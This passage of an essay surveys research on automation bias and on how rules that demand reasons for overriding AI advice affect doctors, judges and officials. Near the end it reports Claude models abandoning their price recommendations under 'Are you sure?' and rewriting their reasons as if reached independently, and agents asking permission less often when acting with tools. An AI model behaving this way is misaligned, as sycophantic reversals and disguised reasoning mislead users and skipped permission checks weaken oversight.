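| AI recommends acting, no questions about waiting | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.50 | Wait |
| No advice, waiting needs an explanation | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Do not act |
| AI recommends acting, waiting needs an explanation | 0.85 | 1.20 | 0.90 | Act |

Neither pressure alone makes the doctor act. A doctor who is penalized only for overriding the advice still waits, and one who only has to explain a delay decides against acting. When both pressures apply, acting becomes the doctor's best option, although it is the worst of the three choices for the patient. With 100 such patients, the doctor would act needlessly on about 85 and do 85 units of harm, compared with 50 units from waiting.

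The penalty for overriding the AI can even make waiting more attractive. Without advice, waiting has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between 12.5% and 50%. After a recommendation to act, that range widens to between about 6% and 50%, because waiting avoids a possible penalty for wrongly overriding the AI. If waiting also carries an extra penalty of 0.40, it doesn't have the lowest expected loss at any level of risk.

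This depends on the doctor having to explain some choices but not others. If the doctor had to explain every decision, including following the AI, and each explanation added a loss of 0.40, the total loss would be 1.25 for acting, 1.60 for not acting and 0.90 for waiting, so waiting would again have the lowest loss. Aschauer's waiver made accountability uneven, because only managers who left the recommendation alone could be sure they wouldn't have to write a justification.

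Nobody has measured the 0.40. Being questioned is also not always unpleasant. Tetlock's accountable participants felt more nervous than the anonymous ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), but they also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15). They only expected to discuss politics with another participant, so their enjoyment probably doesn't extend to a doctor explaining a delay to a hospital's lawyers.

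None of the experiments described so far combined AI advice, an option to wait and an audience that would demand reasons. The people who answered film questions could say "I don't know", but nobody would ask them why. The managers in Aschauer's study faced a board but had to give a forecast. The intensive-care physicians could ask a senior colleague for help without penalty. These experiments therefore did not test whether people who expect questions would wait more often, to avoid overriding the AI, or less often, because they would have to explain the delay.

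## What happens at work when overriding the AI requires a reason?

Hospitals, courts and government offices already ask staff to explain why they departed from a computer's advice, though the software is mostly much simpler than current AI. The clearest evidence comes from prescribing, because researchers could randomly choose which doctors had to give a reason.

### A reason in the patient's record

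Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other infections that antibiotics cannot cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the published plan for a large American trial, notes that these doctors may already know the guidelines, in which case teaching them again would achieve little. The researchers therefore tested three other ways to change their prescribing, randomly assigning whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three.

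In one intervention, the software asked for a written justification whenever a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that did not call for one, and put the answer in the patient's record. If the doctor left the box empty, the record would state that there was no justification. In the second, a prompt suggested alternative treatments but did not ask for an explanation. In the third, doctors received regular emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescribing with that of the best-performing colleagues.

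In 2016, Meeker and colleagues reported the results from 47 practices with 248 clinicians. The table shows how often, at the start and end of the 18-month trial, clinicians prescribed antibiotics when the guidelines advised against them.

| Intervention | Start | End | Extra fall compared with no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
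| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Comparison with colleagues | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

The justification and the comparison had statistically reliable effects, but the suggested alternatives did not. But the justification reduced prescribing by only 2 points more than the suggestions did, so much of its effect could have come from the interruption rather than the need to explain. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in practices with no intervention, perhaps partly because clinicians knew researchers were watching them.

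Requiring a justification lost most of its effect once the software stopped asking for one. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports a follow-up 12 months later and gives slightly different figures for the end of the trial. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who had been writing justifications and fell from 14% to 12% in the control clinics, so the gap shrank from about 8 points to 2. Among clinicians who had received the comparison with colleagues, prescribing rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, which left a gap of almost 6 points with the control clinics.

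Having to explain each prescription may have led doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics without changing their minds about the drugs. Being compared with colleagues may have given them a lasting wish to prescribe as cautiously as those colleagues did. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials, found that interventions with accountability and feedback reduced unnecessary prescribing more consistently than communication training or stand-alone digital tools. The review groups accountability with feedback, so it can't show how much requiring a reason contributes.

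### An alert that was hard to override

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a much stronger obstacle. Warfarin, a drug against blood clots, can cause dangerous bleeding when a patient also takes the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. In a trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, 1,981 clinicians had either a new alert about this combination or the usual intervention by a pharmacist. The new alert, which the hospitals' parent organisation, Penn Medicine, describes as a "nearly hard stop", blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

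With the new system, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the usual system. The ten-minute limit may make the usual system look less effective than it was, since a pharmacist who called after half an hour could still have changed the prescription.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the group with the new alert had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because it thought the new alert would obviously work, which would make it unethical to leave other patients with the old system.

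The researchers counted every abandoned order as a success, including any that the patient needed. According to Strom, about 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A perfect score would have meant leaving some patients without proper treatment. The alert also reversed the default, so a doctor who moved on without responding to it withheld the drug, perhaps unintentionally.

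Such harm seems to be unusual. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. The exceptions it mentions are Strom's trial and a study in which infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged shorter courses of antibiotics. But most alerts warn about well-established dangers, so these results are better evidence about the effects of good advice than of bad advice.

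Asking for reasons can also reveal that a doctor who seems to be overriding an alert is postponing the decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined software that recommended blood pressure drugs for patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. The reasons they selected most often were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or discuss the drug with the patient. The software also preselected an order for the recommended drug, but doctors signed only about a third of the orders they placed this way.

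These doctors evidently did not feel bound by the default. But selecting "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" is easy and doesn't prove that anyone repeated it. A hospital that counted all these responses as rejections would overestimate how often its doctors disagreed with the software. If it then pressed them to reject fewer alerts, it would mainly discourage them from checking.

### Bail in Kentucky

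In June 2011, a Kentucky law gave judges a recommendation they could override by stating a reason. When the police arrest someone there, a court officer describes the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge sets bail within minutes. The officer also has a risk score from 0 to 24, based mostly on the defendant's criminal record. The judge hears only whether the risk is low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

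Before the law took effect, officers and judges could discuss a case without mentioning the defendant's risk level. The law required judges to consider it and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could still require money bail for these defendants but had to give a reason. A few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

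Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to only 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had always followed the recommendation to release these defendants without money bail. The median judge did so for 37% of them, overriding the recommendation in nearly two-thirds of cases. Some judges followed it more than 70% of the time and others almost never.

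The recommendation still substantially affected judges' decisions. Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants as a comparison group. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%.

The rises of 15 points in one study and 4 in the other can be partly reconciled. Many defendants had already been paying their bail and going home, so they would have been released whether or not the judge required money. The two studies also selected cases differently.

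### Just below the line

The law may have changed decisions partly by making judges consider the risk level. To separate this from the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each boundary between risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to defendants just below a boundary.

| Boundary | Before the law | After the law | Change |
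|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after the law only those with 13 came with a recommendation for release. The gap between the two groups' rates of release without money bail grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so the recommendation increased such releases by about 40% in relative terms, assuming that judges had always considered the risk level.

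The lower boundary can be used to check that assumption. Both groups there received the same recommendation, so the gap between them should have stayed constant unless judges started paying more attention to the risk level. The gap grew from 7.9 points before the law to 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases (7.9/9.9).

At the upper boundary, the word "moderate" instead of "high" might have had a new effect in the other 20%. Albright calculates that this wording could have an effect of at most 8.1 points, and a fifth of that is 1.6. The recommendation's own effect was therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

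The recommendation also made a difference in cases where judges could easily see without it that the person was low-risk. For people accused of a minor offence who had no risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

The increase in actual releases did not last. Stevenson and Doleac report that within a couple of years, the release rate was lower than before the law. That comparison has no control group, and Albright's data end in mid-2013, so other changes may have contributed. Judges may also have learned that nobody would question "flight risk" as a reason. The Kentucky law was still in force when the release rate fell, whereas the antibiotic prompts lost most of their effect after they stopped.

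### Did judges want cover?

Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges in the way Surden describes, because if a defendant they released committed a crime, they could reply that the state had recommended the release.

Suppose wrongly releasing someone is four times as bad for the judge as wrongly detaining someone. The judge will detain anyone whose risk is above 20%. If a recommendation to release removes a quarter of the blame for a wrongful release, that mistake becomes only three times as bad and the threshold rises to 25%. The judge then releases defendants with a risk between 20% and 25%, although their estimated risk has not changed.

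Albright's evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. Judges in New York said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for someone who later killed, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

The Kentucky figures also fit other explanations. Judges might have released more people out of respect for the legislature's wishes, or because giving even a brief explanation at the end of a phone call was a nuisance. The data don't measure blame, and in the courtroom experiments, following an algorithm did not protect judges from it. Still, Albright shows convincingly that the recommendation affected decisions through something other than the risk information it contained.

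Removing a recommendation may also affect decisions. Albright cites a study by Hausman in which releases fell by half after the US immigration authority's software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the loss of the recommendation may not be the only cause.

Requiring judges to give reasons might improve decisions if it made them override the algorithm less often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) examined bail decisions in another setting and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. But the requirement could also discourage overrides by the minority of judges who had information the algorithm lacked.

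### Who is watching the judge

Kentucky judges have to win elections, and voters may not notice when a judge jails someone harmless. Stevenson and Doleac think this helps explain why the recommendation to release had so little effect on jail numbers. They also found little effect in Virginia, where the legislature appoints judges. The state introduced a tool in 2002 to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could spare prison or jail, but the share of eligible offenders spared went from 34% to 33%.

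In New Jersey, by contrast, jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. The governor appoints judges there, and two successive governors had championed reform. New Jersey changed its whole bail system at once, so the risk tool may not have caused the drop. But the comparison fits research on accountability, which finds that people lean towards what they think their audience wants.

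Elections also let researchers compare the same judges under more and less scrutiny. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who missed court or were arrested again changed little.

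Scrutiny apparently made these judges follow the algorithm more without making their decisions much more effective. But the algorithm was recommending harsher decisions, which nervous judges might have made anyway. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges also give harsher sentences as an election approaches. We could conclude that scrutiny increases reliance on algorithms in general only if it also made judges follow more recommendations to release.

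Judges can also use a score to justify a decision reached for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges cited risk scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions, which eased the competing pressures of heavy caseloads, the law and public opinion. So a high score mentioned in a court file may not have influenced the judge.

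### Supervisors in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, call screeners decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. Since 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later end up in care. For the highest scores, the county's default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to override that default.

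De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a technical fault that made the tool show some incorrect scores. Screeners made different decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required approval. They could read the allegation and look up the family's history themselves, which probably helped them notice when a score did not fit the case.

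That result is encouraging, but screeners might have rejected even more of the incorrect scores without the approval rule. The rule also applied only to the highest scores, so simply comparing cases with and without it wouldn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of higher risk.

In interviews that Kawakami and colleagues published in 2022, workers who used the tool described organisational pressures that affected how much they relied on it. These accounts are compatible with De-Arteaga's findings, because a screener may override a plainly wrong score but accept a doubtful one, where an override is harder to justify to a supervisor. The pressure also favours investigating, which looks cautious but can harm the family, because an unnecessary investigation is less likely to make the news than the county's failure to protect a child.

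### Scrutiny on one side only

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, which recommends what officials should do next in a person's case. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it under freedom of information law, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. According to the newspaper, officials had to write an explanation to reject a recommendation but could accept one with a click. The Home Office said humans remained responsible for each decision.

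The documents show how the Home Office designed the process, but not how officials behaved. They don't establish that anyone accepted a bad recommendation to avoid writing an explanation, or that the process was unlawful. But like the waiver in Aschauer's forecasting experiment, the design holds people less accountable for following the AI than for overriding it. The waiver did not make managers follow an AI's forecast more, so the design's effect on immigration officials is hard to predict.

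The allegations against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, involve a stronger form of pressure. One of its subsidiaries developed nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the algorithm's prediction, and that those who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, which leaves an employee almost no room to disagree with the algorithm, whatever their reason.

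Patients' families sued in Minnesota, alleging that the company used the algorithm to refuse care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. To decide whether the claims could proceed, the judge assumed the allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the targets existed or that they led to wrongful refusals.

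### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, policing and migration. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, or decide not to use the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

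Article 14 requires that staff be able to override the AI, but it does not forbid an employer from requiring reasons only for overrides, or from counting overrides in a performance review. A form with an "accept" button and a box for objections could literally meet the requirement, although a court might find that staff under a strict target lacked the authority that Article 26 requires. Article 14 also does not explicitly mention postponing a decision. Choosing not to use the output in a particular case comes close, but an official who does that may still have to decide by the end of the day.

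Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

### Which cases isolate the need to explain?

Meeker's trial comes closest to isolating the effect of having to give a reason, because it randomly assigned practices to give reasons. But the demand came with an interruption and a box to fill in. The prompt that suggested alternatives shows roughly what an interruption can do alone. No group typed a reason that nobody would see, so the trial can't separate the effort of typing from the effect of others seeing the reason. Strom's trial was also randomised, but its alert blocked the order and made certification deliberately inconvenient,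 so it mainly tested effort and a new default.

The other cases isolate the effect of requiring a reason less well. Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the need for a reason at the same time. The election study isolates a change in scrutiny, but that scrutiny comes from voters who may want harshness, not from a supervisor who wants an explanation. In Allegheny County, the riskiest cases were the ones that needed approval. The accounts of the Home Office and UnitedHealth include no comparison with similar staff who were free to disagree.

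In Meeker's trial, the guidelines behind the prompts were also sound. Doctors who avoided writing a justification were usually doing the right thing, so we can't tell from the trial how often requiring one would make people follow bad advice. The cases of Strom's four patients suggest that it could happen, since a rule that was right for most people delayed treatment these four needed.

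## What weakens the pull without losing good advice?

Making Strom's drug alert easier to dismiss would have helped the four patients whose treatment it delayed, but it would have exposed others to dangerous bleeding. Likewise, people who follow AI recommendations less will make fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong but more when it is right, so a remedy has to prevent more harm than it causes.

### A standard for remedies

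Suppose people choose between two answers, and a remedy reduces how often they follow wrong advice from 60% to 48% and how often they follow right advice from 94% to 90%. That is a 12-point gain and a 4-point loss, but the net effect depends on how often the advice is right. The table shows the effect on 1,000 decisions.

| How often the AI is right | Mistakes prevented when it is wrong | Mistakes added when it is right | Net effect |
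|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 | 24 | 24 fewer mistakes |
| 75% | 30 | 30 | No change |
| 90% | 12 | 36 | 24 more mistakes |

If an AI is right 75% of the time, right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, so a one-point drop in how often people follow right advice cancels the benefit of a three-point drop in how often they follow wrong advice. In general, if the AI is right with probability *a*, a remedy improves decisions overall only if it reduces how often people follow wrong advice by more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times the reduction for right advice. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%, so remedies have to target errors more precisely as the AI gets more accurate.

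The ratio weights all mistakes equally. The remedy in the bottom row would still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did more than three times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

Overall accuracy can't show whether a remedy made people more discerning or just changed how much they trusted the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured people's responses to right and wrong advice separately.

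### Thinking before the advice appears

Having people write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's gives them something to compare it with. Psychologists call such measures "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick acceptance, and Buçinca and colleagues published an influential test of them in 2021. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises evidence that in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer first or withholding information from them reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

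The measures don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

People who record their own answer first can still be swayed by wrong AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, before and after showing them AI advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. On average, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done slightly better without the AI. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, analysts who had already taken a side also usually gave it up when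 the agent contradicted them.

The intensive-care physicians in Festor's simulation also committed to a dose first and did better, but the unsafe doses they saw were unusually easy to reject. None of these three experiments compared people who had to commit first with people who didn't, so commitment may have helped in all of them. It could also do harm, because people already tend to give advice too little weight, and a written answer may make them defend their errors as well as their correct judgements. Recording a view first is easiest to justify when the person is about as accurate as the AI. It also has a legal advantage, since mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag.

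Delaying the advice gives people time to think without requiring a written answer, but some will finish before it arrives. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested this with simulated medical emergencies and a countdown clock. Participants answered and moved on before seeing the AI's recommendation in 103 of the 306 decisions where it was correct and 31 of the 102 where it was incorrect. The delay therefore hid about a third of the advice, whether right or wrong, and three-quarters of all the recommendations were correct. Missing a correct recommendation only hurt participants who had answered incorrectly, because they lost the chance to fix their answer.

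### Warnings

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments, one with 175 students and two with 198 and 243 online participants. Participants classified invented tissue samples by which of two cell colours was more common. A fictitious AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Some participants read a warning beforehand. The last column of the table is calculated from the error rates for each type of sample.

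| Experiment | What participants were told | Mistakes when the AI was wrong | Mistakes per 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 2.1 |
| | "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 2.6 |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 3.4 |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 2.5 |
| | No warning | 30% | 3.6 |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 3.8 |
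| | No warning | 35% | 3.9 |
| | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% (same samples) | 1.9 |

When the AI was right, participants who had its advice made mistakes only 1% to 2% of the time, with or without a warning. The warnings in the first two experiments easily meet the standard, because they prevented mistakes with almost no loss of good advice.

The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning reduced mistakes on wrong advice by only 3 percentage points, which could be chance. In the two experiments combined, it reduced these mistakes from 32% to 24%. Even with the warning, people in the third experiment made twice as many mistakes as those who worked without the AI.

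Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. That seems harmless, but their evidence is weak, because the difference between 13% and 20% was not statistically reliable. They also conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was switched off. By then, mistakes on the affected samples had fallen to 15% in the warned group and 24% in the unwarned group, but that difference was not reliable either.

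The warnings may have done so little harm because the task was easy. Anyone who became suspicious could look at the sample and see which colour was more common. A radiologist who becomes suspicious of a rating for an ambiguous shadow can't check it so easily and may reject right advice along with wrong. The experiments also lasted only about 15 minutes, whereas a warning that appears every day in a hospital could become as easy to ignore as a routine drug alert.

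Longer training has not solved the problem. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Those with access to accurate advice on all six cases scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3%. The gap might have been larger without the course.

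### Explanations

An explanation could meet the standard better than a general warning if it exposed the flaw in a particular recommendation. The AI showed half of the participants in the car experiment how much the car's features had influenced its answer. Matschak and colleagues then used a survey to study how these explanations might affect people's decisions.

People who found the AI's reasoning clearer abandoned correct answers less often when the analysis adjusted for their other attitudes. But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were linked to abandoning correct answers more often. These indirect effects outweighed the direct benefit (0.43 against −0.26 on a standardised scale), so overall, people who found the reasoning clearer abandoned correct answers more often.

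This is a plausible account of how explanations can backfire, but the experiment only partly supports it. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and measured attitudes after the task, so people who had followed the AI for other reasons may have decided afterwards that it was competent. The explanations were only weakly correlated with abandoning correct answers (0.105). That corresponds to about 0.3 more such mistakes per person over 12 cars, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations hardly affected how often people corrected wrong answers.

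Mishra and colleagues also asked people to judge used-car prices, but their AI was right 75% of the time. Explanations made their 240 participants more accurate by making them follow the AI more in general, which helps when most of its advice is right. The same shift would not have helped with Matschak's AI, which was right only half the time.

The AI in Mishra's experiment made one assessment from each car's photographs and another from its specifications, then combined them. Some participants saw both assessments. When the assessments agreed, these participants followed the combined advice more, although the researchers had ensured that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change people's decisions. The extra information about how the AI reached its answer was persuasive, but it didn't help people find errors.

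Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to the line in a company report that contains a figure would meet that condition, but a coloured patch on an X-ray probably wouldn't, because the radiologist still has to interpret it. Bihorac cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI predictions reduced 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

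### Offering more than one answer

Some proposed remedies would change the advice itself. IT之家 reports that the researchers behind the experiment with 50 analysts suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both sides or ask for the user's view first. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) proposes that an AI give evidence for and against the user's own ideas without recommending anything.

Offering several options did no better than giving a single answer in the most relevant trial. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six difficult cases each. The AI gave some physicians a single recommended treatment, others two or three treatments to consider, and others up to three to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis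 experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did best, although the AI was worse at these cases than they were. They did significantly better than physicians shown options to avoid, but not significantly better than those given no advice (*p* = 0.077) or options to consider (*p* = 0.14).

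Sivaraman and colleagues think a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the patient. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a slightly different dose, and such doses were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation. One physician said they "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw several options complained of confusion when the options conflicted, and they chose one of the AI's treatments about as readily when the options were poor as when they were good.

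These options were the treatments that the model ranked highest. An agent that made a good case for each of two defensible methods might work better. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) supports this idea with a test of 48 people doing data analysis. They rarely thought of alternatives to the agent's choices on their own, but they over-relied on the agent less often when they saw paths it had not taken.

Using several AI advisers can also give people alternatives. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw predictions from three AIs were more accurate than people who saw one when predicting incomes (74% against 71%) and dating decisions (68% against 64%). They were no more accurate when predicting whether offenders would commit another crime, and seeing five AIs' predictions was no better than seeing three. The benefit would probably shrink if the advisers shared the same preferences, as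 copies of the analysts' agent usually did.

### Stating doubt and allowing delay

Showing an AI's confidence with each recommendation can help people decide which ones to follow. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on the half of its cases where its confidence is high and 75% of the time on the rest, for an average of 85%. A doctor is 80% sure of a different answer, only two answers are possible, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If the doctor knows only the average, the AI's answer has a 59% chance of being right, so the doctor should follow it every time. If the doctor also sees the AI's confidence, that chance is 83% when confidence is high and 43% when it is low, so the doctor should follow the AI only in the high-confidence cases.

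Displaying the AI's confidence works only if that confidence matches its accuracy and people use it properly. Mishra and colleagues note that the effects of these displays vary with people's expertise, how they rate their own competence and how uncertain the task is.

An AI could also mention waiting as an option and state its downside. For example, it might tell a doctor that a second scan would probably settle the diagnosis but would delay treatment by two hours. Whether this would make people wait when they should is untested. A related trial suggests that an AI can do harm by pressing for a decision. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared an AI agent that guided people's reflections with a written journal containing the same questions. The agent was instructed to get a decision at each step and asked again when people hesitated. Pressing people in this way was its only behaviour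 linked to a worse outcome, while people who kept the journal answered the same questions without harm. One participant explained, "For this study I had to choose one direction." The paper suggests limiting how often an agent may ask for a decision. However, people who were already struggling may have prompted more of these requests, so the link need not be causal.

Developers who want an AI to pause and consult its user also have to test whether it does so in practice. *DelegationBench* (2026) measured when AI agents ask for permission before an action such as permanently deleting a file. Every model asked less often when it was using tools than it said someone should when it was only judging.

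Reviewing real conversations can uncover some problems. Anthropic examined about 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models from one week in December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in roughly 1 in 1,300. But the agent that swayed the analysts made honest arguments for defensible options, so a search for distortion would probably miss that kind of influence.

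### "Are you sure?"

Asking for the user's view first may protect the user's judgement but bias the AI's. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected 350,000 price recommendations from two smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. They gave each model a product description and a price suggested by someone else, such as an intern, a manager or a consulting firm. Both models' recommendations moved towards the suggested price, though less when it was economically implausible.

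The order mattered most. When Claude recommended a price first and the researchers then challenged it with a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", it often switched to the suggested price and rewrote its reasons as if it had reached that price independently. GPT-5.4 Mini changed its answer more cautiously. Under repeated challenges, Claude usually resisted a price of $10, which was below the product's unit cost of $12, but it usually accepted an equally indefensible price of $160.

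Asking "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor test of a recommendation. A manager who suggests a price, challenges the AI and receives a well-argued endorsement may believe that two independent judgements agree, when the AI has copied the manager's. Newer or larger models may be less easily swayed, but users can't tell from a fluent justification whether theirs is.

Software could reduce this problem by having the AI record its answer before seeing the user's, then showing both. If the AI later changed its answer, the original would stay visible, and the AI would have to identify the new fact or argument that justified the change. Cohen and Hage-Youssef did not test this design, but they found that Claude gave way most easily after committing to an answer, which suggests that the original answer needs protecting even then.

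### Rules for organisations

Many employers now ask people for reasons only when they override the AI. The obvious correction is to ask for reasons when they follow it as well. Matschak and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a version in which people explain why they accepted an AI's explanation and changed their first answer.

Asking staff to explain every decision would take a lot of time and might produce stock phrases like the Kentucky judges' "flight risk". An employer could instead ask about a random sample of decisions. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions and override the AI in 100. Requiring explanations only for overrides would produce 100 explanations. Asking about a random tenth of all decisions would produce about the same number, roughly 90 for following the AI and 10 for overriding it. Staff would then be no more likely to be questioned when they overrode the AI than when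 they followed it. This approach is also untested, and staff might start rejecting good advice to prove their independence.

The sample should include decisions to hold off, and the employer should record these separately from overrides, since many of the dismissed kidney-drug alerts seem to have been postponed decisions. Staff also need to know whom to call and how long they can wait. Supervisors could then judge the reasons for waiting as well as the outcome. Research on process accountability supports this in general, but nobody has tested it on people who hold off after AI advice.

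Rewards might also help. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy made them follow wrong advice less and say "I don't know" more often.

Whichever rule an employer chooses, it should measure how the rule affects staff's response to both right and wrong advice. This is hard to do in ordinary work if the AI is good, because wrong advice is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 48% in how often staff follow wrong advice, a hospital would need about 270 wrong recommendations with the rule and 270 without it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, that would take about 2,700 decisions per group, and the hospital would have to learn the right answer in each case. It could get results sooner with a training exercise that mixes right and wrong recommendations on old cases whose outcomes it already knows, which would put no patient at risk.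 Staff may be more alert in an exercise than on an ordinary afternoon, so the results would probably show their ability to catch the AI's mistakes rather than how often they catch them in ordinary work.
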